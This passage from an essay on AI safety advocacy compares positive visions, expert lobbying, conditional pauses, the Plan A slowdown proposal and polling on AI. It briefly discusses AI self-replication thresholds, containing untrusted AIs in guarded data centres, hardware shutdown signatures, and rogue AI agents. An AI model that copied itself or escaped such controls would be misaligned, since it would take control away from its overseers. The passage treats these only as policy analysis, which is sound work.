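She still takes the dangers seriously. If AI kills people or takes control from them, they can no longer experiment. But if governments prevent this by concentrating enormous power, she thinks they have failed as well. An economy in which AI systems or a few rich companies do all the inventing while most people look on would not be dynamic either.

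Postrel lists five features of dynamist rules, and Toner matches several of them to existing ideas in AI policy. Rules should let people act on their own knowledge, which favours transparency and openly available models. They should allow credible, enforceable commitments, which outside auditors can help check. They should protect criticism, as whistleblower laws do. The other two features are simple, general rules that people can combine in many ways, and a framework within which groups can set more specific rules of their own. Toner says she has no solutions, only a better way to look at the problem.

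Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, has a more concrete version, which he calls "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He wants people to speed up technology selectively, favouring technologies that help them defend themselves rather than attack, and that spread power rather than concentrate it.

He illustrates this with a pandemic in 2042. Scientists sequence the virus within a day, and people's pocket air testers receive an update that detects it. Soon any modern hospital can make a vaccine from open instructions. Most people breathe filtered air, and about 60 percent of them also put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Two months later the disease is gone, without anyone ordering a lockdown. The scene works well because readers can picture each piece of equipment and understand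 what it replaces.

Buterin found that defence was not enough to inspire people, so in this sequel to his 2023 essay he added a second aim, to "thrive" as well as survive. He argues that the same research often serves both aims. For instance, studies of how viruses linger in the body after Covid may also help with Alzheimer's disease, and solar panels make a country both richer and harder to cripple.

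### What a vision can do for a campaign

Most people who recommend leading with a positive vision start with motivation. Amodei writes that fear "is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough". This claim applies to both the public and activists, who have to keep going for years. Some people fight hardest when they have nothing to lose, but others need something to protect, and a campaign focused only on extinction will not keep them. Research on climate and health messages gives this some support, though quitting smoking is very different from supporting a treaty on AI.

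Another argument is that a positive vision helps the officials, researchers and lawmakers who have to decide what to build. They can avoid every disaster on a list and still end up with a bad outcome that was not on it. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* warns that the change superintelligence brings will be too fast and too large for people to muddle through without a vision. Planners who know what outcome they want can work backwards to the institutions it needs.

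William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues in his series *Better Futures* that humanity could avoid every obvious catastrophe and still fall far short of what is possible. As an illustration, suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of survival, and the future would be half as good as possible if humanity survived. The expected value is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45 of the best possible. Removing all the risk of extinction raises it only to 0.5, while making the future as good as possible raises it to 0.9.

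The result depends heavily on *s*. If the chance of survival is only 10 percent, the expected value is 0.05. Removing the risk would raise it to 0.5, while perfecting the future would raise it only to 0.1. So MacAskill's argument is persuasive to someone who thinks humanity will probably survive, but MIRI, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone, can reasonably set it aside. The calculation also assumes that people could agree on *q* and improve it, which many would dispute.

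Toner is wary of this kind of planning. People in AI safety sometimes ask for a "theory of victory", and nearly all the answers she has heard involve a single project building AGI. She accepts that working backwards from a goal is a fine way to think about strategy, but warns that planners who become attached to one outcome may give an organisation enough power to impose it, and put off asking what that organisation will do next.

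The third argument is about the people who build AI. Some engineers respond to a proposed pause by asking what they are supposed to look forward to. They see governments decaying, people ageing and dying, social media making everyone stupider, and perhaps a worsening climate. Superintelligence looks to them like the one thing that could fix all this, so they would rather gamble on it than accept the slow death they expect from a pause. If that despair drives some of them to work on AI, a campaign could weaken it by showing another way to solve these problems and by helping to solve some sooner.

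This is a plausible account of certain people, especially accelerationists who sincerely dream of ending ageing. The evidence comes mostly from knowing such people, and nobody has shown how many engineers think this way or would change jobs if they felt more hopeful. The account also explains individuals much better than companies. Amodei attributes AI's basic development to powerful market forces, and if a more hopeful engineer resigns, the company will probably find a replacement within weeks. A vision of a good pause might still matter when employees choose sides, for example when someone asks them to sign a statement about slowing down.

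Such a vision has to compete with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which may inspire the public but also make a pause less appealing to the people the argument from despair is meant to reach. Only a vision that promises some of the same cures without superintelligence can both inspire the public and build support for a pause.

Richard Ngo made the argument about movement culture during the 2023 debate on pausing AI, when he worked at OpenAI. He imagined two futures for the AI safety community. In one, its members know more about the newest models than anyone else. Young researchers come for the interesting conversations, people build demonstrations for fun, and when the public demands regulation, there are plenty of competent people to run it. In the other, the community resembles the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away researchers. Someone had already told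 one researcher, a friend of Ngo's, that he was worse than Hitler. Members feel guilty about paying for ChatGPT, judge one another by how depressed they are, and obstruct useful safety research in case it also makes AI more capable, as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power.

Supporters of a pause answered that Ngo had set up the comparison to favour his side. One reversed it, describing a friendly research community that makes progress too slowly and draws more talent into making AI powerful, while the activists build a broad coalition, get laws passed and move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Ngo granted that climate activists had helped to fund renewable energy. He thought money would do less for alignment research, because its results are harder to measure, lack of funding holds it back less and the problem changes faster. Others replied that activists can keep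 their true beliefs and drop the false ones, or that campaigning can also be absorbing and fun.

Ngo wanted campaigners to consider how their campaign affects the people who join it, but he did not ask them to stop demanding strong rules. His argument supports a positive vision only indirectly, since curiosity about the models attracts researchers in his happier scenario, and a group could have plenty of curiosity without a vision of the future. His prediction is also hard to check, because a movement that becomes gloomier may be reacting to bad news.

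### Why a vision might not work

People agree much more easily about what counts as a disaster than about what counts as a good life. Members of a coalition against extinction don't have to take a position on embryo screening, but Amodei's forecast includes a great deal of it, along with mood-improving drugs and control over ageing. A church that would oppose superintelligence could also reject much of his essay. Campaigners can avoid these disputes by keeping their vision vague, but then nobody can use it to guide decisions.

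Forethought tries to escape this by aiming for an intermediate state, which it calls "viatopia", instead of a narrow ideal or piecemeal repairs. In viatopia, society would have the resources, wisdom and flexibility to choose a destination later. Toner's dynamism has the same advantage, since people with different goals can accept the same open process. She admits that "dynamism" may be little better than other pleasant terms such as "human flourishing", but thinks it is more honest about the downsides, because openness and risk-taking bring mess and failures. These replies are good enough for planners, but voters would find it hard to get excited about institutional flexibility, so the campaign would still need something like Buterin's air testers.

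Some critics object that these visions assume the hard part, aligning AI, is over. Amodei openly makes this assumption. He says that an aligned AI would not break laws or hurt people to reach its goals, and that if the AI is not aligned, "we're back to talking about risks". A vision of a good pause avoids that assumption but requires governments to keep the most dangerous systems shut out for decades. An open process depends on people having time to adapt. Markets and voluntary cooperation work well when everyone can learn the rules before they change again. If AI changes them every few months, people may never settle into the arrangements that Toner wants to protect.

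A company can also use a positive vision to argue for building AI faster. Amodei foresaw this and had kept fairly quiet about the benefits, because an AI company that praises them can sound like a propagandist and because he thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting one's own interests. But his entente asks democracies to scale up AI quickly, as his company was doing. His 2026 call to pace development shows that he did not think the vision always justified speed, but a competitor could still repeat everything he says about cancer and leave out the safety work. Campaigners can make that harder by tying the benefit to the restriction. If they say that narrow medical AI will bring the cures, nobody can quote them in support of building superintelligence.

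The remaining objection is that people who offer a positive vision may have a stake in it. Gebru and colleagues dismissed the hopeful ending of the 2023 letter as fantasy, and people who distrust technology companies may feel the same about a promise from a chief executive. A reader asked even Ngo to disclose more clearly that he worked at OpenAI, and he did so within the hour. Buterin has no frontier AI company to promote, but his essay devotes a long passage to how useful the cryptocurrency world will be, so he has an interest too.

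A more trusted speaker, such as a doctor or a union leader, would help somewhat, but they would still be repeating someone else's forecast. A promise that people can check would be more convincing. Amodei suggests that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. A company that accepted a binding duty to share its medical discoveries would give sceptics a stronger reason to believe him than any essay could.

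### From a vision to a demand

To give a legislator something to vote for, a vision must specify who has to act and what they must do or stop doing, and explain why the good future won't arrive without that rule. Amodei has trouble explaining this in much of his essay because he expects the market to deliver most benefits anyway. The demands that follow from his essay, such as chip controls against rivals and quicker drug approvals, are not rules for making AI safe. Finally, a vision needs a measure that works during the dangerous period before the good future, including a trigger and someone who decides whether it has been met.

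Buterin's essay comes closest. He added the policies after AI safety critics told him that defensive technology would help if superintelligence was fifty years away, but not if it was six. He found this the most compelling objection to his earlier essay, which had no plan for slowing down anything dangerous.

Buterin's main answer is legal liability. People harmed by AI could sue its users, the companies that offered it as a service or its developers. He would also consider making owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks while causing a catastrophe. A hospital that could be sued if an AI hijacked its servers for an attack would have a strong reason to secure them. This follows from the vision, in which well-defended computers and laboratories make catastrophes rare. A legislature could pass such a law without deciding which AI models are dangerous. He prefers this to rules based on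 training costs, which can go out of date quickly. California's failed safety bill SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

Liability would do little to stop an army, and Buterin thinks armies are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. His most advanced design would require a small trusted chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer laptops. The hardware would stop running unless it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so no government could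 quietly exempt its own machines.

Buterin thinks attempts to slow technology cannot work forever, but his proposal for a pause is unusually precise about the action, the duration and the hardware. It is less precise about the trigger. He would act on "warning signs" that nearly superintelligent AI was starting to risk catastrophic damage, but he does not say which signs would count or which bodies would control the shutdown. The all-or-nothing design is a sensible safeguard, but militaries would be very hard to persuade because they would have to let foreigners switch off their computers. Buterin also regards both policies as stopgaps, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

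The rest of his vision needs money and would have to be ready by then. Open vaccines and cheap air testers benefit everyone but are often hard to profit from, so he wants new ways of funding them, preferably without a central planner. A parliament could approve that funding and the liability law next year. The weekly signatures would first need an international agreement much like the one PauseAI wants.

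## Two other strategies: narrow expert advocacy, and a slowdown with a plan for growth

A parliament can pass a liability law like Buterin's without public pressure. Some people in AI safety think this is true of most useful AI rules, and that public campaigns make such rules harder to pass, whether they warn of danger or promise a good future. They would leave the work to experts who talk to officials and companies, with help from small groups that each care about one effect of AI. Others want to combine the demand for a slowdown and the promise of a good future in one detailed plan.

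### The case against building a movement

Leicht made the fullest case for staying small in September 2025, two weeks before MIRI's book came out. His starting point is that nobody knows much yet about which AI policies will be useful. The right rule depends on how good Chinese models are, how developers divide their computing power between training models and running them, and which stage of training produces new abilities, all of which keep changing. A movement that had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10²⁵ computing operations per training run, would now be asking for something unworkable.

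A small expert group can drop an outdated request quickly, but a movement that tries to do so may split, as Leicht warned. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and stay united, since they could count road deaths to see whether they were making progress. AI safety campaigners can't check their progress this way, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories may even do harm, for example if companies stop releasing their strongest models but keep using them internally.

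The modest rules that experts like, such as transparency and protection for whistleblowers, are too dull to draw large protests. Organisers therefore need bigger themes, and Leicht expects those themes (jobs, the environment, inequality, dislike of big technology companies) to become the movement's main focus. This would also weaken its influence on politicians, which comes from promising votes in return for action. If its members want "AI regulation" in general, a politician can win their votes with any law that sounds strict, and has less reason to pass the one that would reduce the danger.

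Leicht also thinks organisers could spoil support that already exists. Legislators care about five thousand activists mainly as a sign of what millions of quieter voters feel. If it comes out that safety funders paid to recruit them, the sign is worthless. This is the harm in astroturfing, or presenting a funded campaign as spontaneous. His example is the Senate's 2025 rejection of a ban on state AI laws. Senators believed the anger against the ban was genuine, and he doubts they would have believed it if safety groups had spent the previous months cultivating the same voters.

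Leicht's alternative is a set of narrow organisations, each speaking for people with a definite stake in AI. He admires Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Similar groups could speak for workers, or for artists worried about copyright. More popular causes are less likely to take over a group that already has a popular cause of its own, and the group's mistakes won't embarrass safety experts if hardly anyone thinks of it as a safety group. Leicht wants these groups to provide "cloud cover and political muscle" for the experts, but he doesn't explain why a group formed to protect artists would use its influence to support a rule about testing frontier models.

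In spring 2026 Leicht described what the experts should do with this cover. They would first get laws on transparency, safety reporting and whistleblowers. Next they would build up a closely supervised market for independent auditors, and then write narrow rules to fix whatever faults the auditors found. He doesn't specify those rules because he thinks nobody knows enough yet to do so. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that auditors might find that a model is too dangerous and that only a worldwide halt would reduce the risk enough, and that his plan doesn't provide for that case.

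Leicht's later essay *Seductive Salience* takes the argument for secrecy, or at least quiet, further. It distinguishes policies that need public pressure from those it ruins. The first kind includes large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs, which will never pass quietly and would help even in a rough version. Frontier safety rules and international treaties have to be precise, because in his view a second-best version can do more harm than no rule. He would keep these out of the news for as long as possible, and would even use campaign money to steer candidates towards other subjects.

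Leicht admits that the democratic objection to this "keeps me up, too". He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to find a solution during their term, and that voters can then judge the result. That answer is reasonable for an ordinary bill, but less reassuring for a technology that safety experts themselves say could do damage no later election would repair. His strategy also needs AI companies to be willing to compromise. He concedes that if they oppose all regulation, advocates have a rational motive to go to the public.

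### A pause that waits for a trigger

An earlier argument for working quietly came out of the 2023 debate on pausing AI. One participant preferred a conditional pause to a ban on everything more powerful than GPT-4, and suggested testing each new model on the tasks it would need to copy itself and keep running without human help. If the model could do, say, 80 percent of them with 80 percent reliability, the developer would have to stop until the developer could show that the model would not copy itself and keep running this way in practice.

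Most people can agree not to build a system that would be very dangerous, and a conditional pause doesn't require any company to give up anything it is already doing. The pause would also start later, when researchers have stronger models to study and governments have clearer evidence to justify continuing it. Its main disadvantage is that it is harder to explain to the public.

The same participant opposed public campaigns for any pause, mainly because of their likely effect inside the companies. The participant argued that the best alignment research happens at the leading labs and is hard to explain to outsiders, so a company under public pressure would do the safety work that looks good. At worst, it would replace its researchers with compliance and public relations staff. Governments might respond with symbolic measures, like bans on plastic straws. The participant acknowledged that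 public pressure gets more done and called this a huge advantage.

Anthropic has since abandoned its pledge, which shows how fragile a voluntary conditional pause is. A law would bind a company's competitors too, and the 2023 proposal did ask for regulation. But the law would have to pass a legislature that the companies are lobbying, and pressure from voters is the obvious way to get it through. A supporter of an earlier pause also raised a timing problem. Governments take years to negotiate treaties, so if they wait to start until a model reaches the threshold, they will probably be too late.

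### Staying out of politics while others write the law

Alex McCoy works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First. In *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer in April 2026, he calls Leicht's view typical of the "anti-politics" of AI safety. He argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that turn up will shape the law. If the AI safety movement doesn't bring one, he writes, "its concerns will be left out."

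McCoy and Leicht mainly disagree about the balance of power. Leicht thinks safety groups have enough money, good ideas and standing in Washington to bargain with the industry now, especially since the companies can see public anger coming. McCoy thinks the industry will always have more money and influence than safety experts, unless the experts ally themselves with people who oppose the industry for other reasons. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees, claims to have raised $140 million. That figure supports McCoy's view of the imbalance, but it doesn't show that a broader alliance would correct it.

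John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, has a similar view but a different temperament. He cares most about extinction but is willing to "take side roads to get to the destination" by talking to parents about their children's chatbots and to neighbours about data centres. He replied to Leicht's 2025 essay with "how dare you", and insisted that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who can talk about the greatest danger to their families.

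Leicht answered that he had nothing against people getting involved, but objected to anyone building that involvement strategically. He thought that if the public felt as strongly as Sherman believed, nobody would need to build a movement. But even people who are already angry need somebody to book a hall and find out which bill is coming up for a vote, and it is hard to say when this help becomes the incubation Leicht warns about.

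Of Leicht's predictions that can be checked against events in 2026, the one about more popular causes has been the most accurate. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes safety as "a very junior partner" in the coalition behind the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data centre bill, which also demands action on electricity prices and the sharing of AI's profits. But Leicht had pictured safety advocates starting a movement and losing control of it, and this one grew largely without them. By April he agreed that the movement "will happen either way", and his advice had narrowed to not attaching the argument about extinction to it.

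He also predicted that opponents would blame AI safety as a whole for a movement's worst members. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to *Transformer*, had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had already parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the labs down. The risk to reputations is real, but nobody has pointed to a bill that failed because of it. *Transformer* also argues the opposite, that a movement gives angry people something better to do.

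Advocates also faced a charge of astroturfing. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to communicate about AI risk as propaganda paid for by "unaccountable dark money". He aimed this at the whole field, so experts who worked quietly with the same funders would probably have faced it too.

There is less evidence that movements can't change their demands. PauseAI has asked for a pause since 2023 and hasn't had to revise that demand, partly because the slogan contains no technical threshold that could go out of date. Leicht's favourite comparison is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which he thought could not move on to another goal. One of his readers pointed out that much the same coalition came back within a decade with new demands, blaming elites for thwarting the old ones, though the reader didn't think this made for good policy.

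A better test of the quiet strategy will come in 2027. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, an August 2026 interview, Leicht expected politicians to say little about AI in the midterm elections, study the results, and then feel that the next Congress had to act. The interview's summary also lists why pausing AI would not work "but a coordinated slowdown might" as a topic, which brings him closer to some of his opponents.

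### Plan A, step by step

The most detailed proposal for a coordinated slowdown came out in July 2026 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, superintelligence ends in catastrophe. *AI 2040* presents the sequel, *Plan A*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this year-by-year story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

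The story starts with a series of alarming AI developments in the late 2020s. An American president realises that the government has lost control of events, but that China would catch up if America slowed down alone. The president therefore proposes a deal with China. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, argues that China would accept because its leaders have similar fears about AI and, since China is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position.

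In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two governments then declare where their computing power is and stop all new training runs while they negotiate. Companies can keep running the models they already have. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029. When training resumes, developers have to publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing, but they may keep customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should also be able to keep the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He wants this openness so that outsiders can spot unsafe practices, and other companies and countries can catch up, preventing a monopoly.

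Verification has to work even if both sides try to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would find existing chips through sales records and by looking for buildings that use as much electricity as a power station produces. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5 percent of them. All these chips would go into licensed data centres, which the other side could inspect with monitoring equipment that needs another year or two of development. Kokotajlo expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

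A government could still hide the other 1.5 percent and train a dangerous model in secret. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone answering for the project estimated a chance of about 10 percent that a secret project would match top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. The same person thought the deal was about 50 percent likely to collapse or badly weaken in that time, so by the project's own estimate, keeping the agreement alive is a bigger problem than catching cheats.

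The plan uses the time an agreement provides to advance AI gradually, rather than keeping everything switched off, because the agreement may not last. Alexander points out that the last nuclear arms treaty between America and Russia expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Under the plan, the two participating countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate until the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. They then pause again for as long as necessary and set millions of these AIs to work on alignment. The AIs run inside heavily guarded data centres because nobody can yet be sure that they are trustworthy. Around 2040, when people are very confident that the AIs can be trusted, the AIs get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

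Meanwhile the economy grows faster than any economy ever has. Rodriguez and Cox put growth at about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033, after which governments limit it to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later, after adjusting for falling prices.

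The authors give a plan of this kind a 5 to 20 percent chance of adoption, and Kokotajlo thinks there would still be a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe if governments adopted it. Together, those figures leave a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. He compares the plan to Russian roulette but thinks every alternative is worse.

### Selling it

Semafor's reviewer noticed that the report describes far more growth than its reputation suggests, and wondered whether "a more optimistic message" would sell it better than fear. Kokotajlo replied that he was trying to analyse the problem carefully, not to persuade anyone. He expected to annoy a lot of people with clumsy framing, and hoped "more savvy people" would turn the work into something inspiring. So the best-known attempt to combine a slowdown with a vision of growth has no campaign behind it,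 and its reception is weak evidence of how well a good campaign would work.

The reviewer also thought the plan read like a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed. The authors partly admit this. Alexander explains that America makes only good decisions in the story because they decided it would, while every other country has to behave believably. Mowshowitz defends them by pointing to Covid, when governments that had seemed incapable of drastic action closed most of their economies within weeks. That shows politicians can act drastically in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that two rivals can keep inspecting each other's data centres for ten years.

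China might not agree to a deal. Some of the critics Mowshowitz discusses think it would accept equality with America but never a deal that kept it behind, while America would insist on staying ahead. He grants that there may be no terms both would accept. Other critics object to the surveillance of chips, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that people in Washington see such rules as ordinary regulation. Mowshowitz thinks the most common objection, that superintelligence isn't coming, is also one of the best, because the plan would be a serious mistake if that were true.

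### What the combination gains and loses

Plan A fixes some of the weaknesses that a pause and a positive vision each have alone. Its supporters can answer people who ask when a pause would end and what would happen to medicine, since training resumes under supervision and Alexander expects cures for cancer by 2035. The plan also focuses on the dangerous years that most positive visions skip.

Semafor's reviewer is probably right that today's AI could support years of growth even if nobody ever trained a better model. Kokotajlo compares this to the arrival of the internet, spread over twenty years. But the enormous dividends come from AI that matches top experts, which companies would build after the first halt. A campaigner who wants to stop at today's level can therefore promise growth like the internet's, but would not be justified in promising $1.6 million.

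The plan also loses allies because it includes growth. It needs many more data centres, which local opponents of AI most want to stop. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the 300 or so people at PauseAI's largest protest with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against a single data centre in Pennsylvania. A trade unionist who supports a slowdown to protect jobs will find that the plan eliminates nearly all jobs. Some people who want a halt are also appalled by how the plan ends. One reader, in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, called handing control to AI within about a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and argued that a simple shutdown had fewer ways to fail and more political momentum.

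Combining a slowdown with growth creates a danger that a plain shutdown would largely avoid. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the new data centres to wooden towers that a city builds to study a fire outside its gates. If the deal collapses, developers can race towards superintelligence with ten or a hundred times the computing power they had before it. Kokotajlo takes this risk seriously and would have governments destroy the data centres built since the agreement. But governments would then have to give up their most productive assets when they trusted each other least.

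Plan A is also hard to explain. Axios introduced its prescription as "slow everything down", in a sentence that left out the growth. If most people hear about Plan A that way, those who oppose a pause will oppose it too, and some who would have supported a pause may read further and not support Plan A.

It may do better as a plan that officials keep ready for a crisis, which is when Alexander hopes politicians will turn to it. A worked-out legal and technical framework is also one of the conditions that da Rui and Fournes listed for an international pause. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a frightened government would choose anything so complicated. With voters angry at AI companies, a candidate could simply promise to take the companies over.

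Kokotajlo has since changed the order of the steps, and now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. His smaller measures include chip tracking, whistleblower protection and a rule that companies use, for example, no more than 20 percent of their computing power for research. Leicht also wants whistleblower protection, but he regards an American slowdown without a treaty as the version most likely both to pass and to backfire, because money and talent would move abroad. Kokotajlo expects such a slowdown to slow China as well, since Chinese developers build heavily on American progress. If he is wrong, America could lose its lead during the first step of the revised plan, before talks with China began.

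## What the public already wants

Most Americans would approve of the general direction if their government slowed American AI companies before approaching China, as Kokotajlo now suggests. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), and 27 percent thought the pace was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

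Other pollsters get similar answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults. In it, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Pew ran the survey months before that summer's news about rogue AI agents, so the news can't explain most of the unease.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 percent of adults were very (38 percent) or somewhat (35 percent) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 86 percent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent did not.

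People who say they are concerned about AI may be telling the pollster how likely they think a disaster is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone can reasonably be concerned about a one percent chance of extinction. The 73 percent is therefore weaker evidence than Roser (2026) suggests in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, which takes it to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out the same ambiguity in a YouGov poll in which 46 percent were concerned that AI might end the human race. When it asked about likelihood instead, only 9 percent thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, and 22 percent thought so for the next fifty years.

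People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting alone. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents, the danger MIRI's argument is about.

### How the question changes the answer

The best baseline for opinion on a pause is Rethink Priorities' online survey of 2,444 Americans in April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's letter. After adjusting the results to represent the adult population, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 percent supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, 25 percent opposed it, 20 percent were neutral and 4 percent did not know. YouGov had just found 58 to 61 percent in favour. YouGov told some respondents that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had, and added that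 other leaders disagreed. This more neutral wording may explain the lower figure, though YouGov also included an objection in one version of its question and still found 60 percent support.

Later polls have asked the public about several different proposals. Two of the pollsters in the table below, the Future of Life Institute (2025) and Demand Progress (2025), are advocacy groups that want the numbers to be high. Gallup is an ordinary polling company.

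| Request | How people could answer | Result | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | One of four options for the pace of AI | 47% | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 |
| Stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | One of the same four options | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 |
| Pause some AI research | For, against or neutral | 51% for, 25% against | Rethink Priorities, 2023 |
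| Pause immediately until developers prove safety | Support for this one proposal | Just under two-thirds for | Future of Life Institute, 2025 |
| Make companies prove safety before release | Yes, no or unsure | 76% yes, 12% no | Demand Progress, 2025 |
| Require independent standards, even if AI slows | For or against | 86% for, 9% against | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 |
| Keep safety rules, even if AI slows | A choice between this and faster AI with fewer rules | About 80% to 9% | Gallup |

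The Future of Life Institute found that almost two-thirds of respondents supported a pause until developers prove AI is safe, but only 30 percent chose a similar option when Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News poll from the same month as Quinnipiac's, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Some of this gap may come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a questioner proposes. Someone who has hardly thought about AI might say yes to waiting until it is safe because that sounds sensible. Pollsters can reduce this effect by asking people to choose between two real proposals. Support for safety rules holds up well when they do, as Gallup's result shows. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development, even though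 the question included the usual argument against a slowdown, the need to stay ahead of countries like China.

The result on stopping may be weaker because some people would accept a pause but prefer a slowdown. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third of the sample must have supported both that and an immediate pause. Campaigners for a pause could find out how many people who want a slowdown would accept a pause by asking them whether they would vote against a politician who supported a full stop.

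The large majorities for regulation have a different weakness, because people can imagine whatever rule they like. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65 percent think the government has done too little to regulate AI. A legislator can't tell from that whether they want frontier models tested or chatbots restricted for children. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, is more specific. It reports that 86 percent want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, which is close to MIRI's more modest request. But support might fall if the question mentioned what the switch would cost to build or how using it would affect businesses.

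Many people also have no settled view. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that around a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions when Pew offers that option. On the pace of AI, 16 percent chose it. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent saying "too fast" in May and almost all the rest saying "about right", so leaving out the "not sure" option probably makes the majority look firmer than it is.

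### What people hope AI will do

Supporters of a positive vision can build on benefits that Americans already see in AI. CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI, and in an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) they saw medical advances as one of its benefits. People are also less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than on the country. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,604 adults in which the most common answer, given by 28 percent, was that AI would affect their own lives somewhat positively. But 19 percent expected a somewhat negative effect and 16 percent a very negative one.

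No benefit has been big enough to convince most voters that AI is worth its costs. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 57 percent thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34 percent thought the reverse. Jobs are a large part of the worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March, seven in ten people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The same people were divided about whether it would help or harm health care, where a positive vision should be strongest.

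Americans have become more pessimistic about AI. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48 percent expected more good than harm from AI and 31 percent expected more harm than good. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 53 percent expected more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 percent expected more good than harm. The comparison is shaky because the questions differ, and another 2023 poll, which described AI as computers that "can think for themselves", found only 9 percent expecting more good than harm. Pew's trend is better evidence because the answer options stayed the same. Roser reports that in 2021, about twice as many people were more concerned than excited as were more excited than concerned. By June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited.

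Most Americans want humans involved when AI is used for important decisions. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 81 percent would want both AI and a human doctor to read a medical scan, even if AI had proved more accurate, while 3 percent would want AI alone. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. These answers suit Keep The Future Human, which proposes that AI remain a tool, but they are a poor starting point for Plan A, in which AIs eventually get the final say over nuclear weapons.

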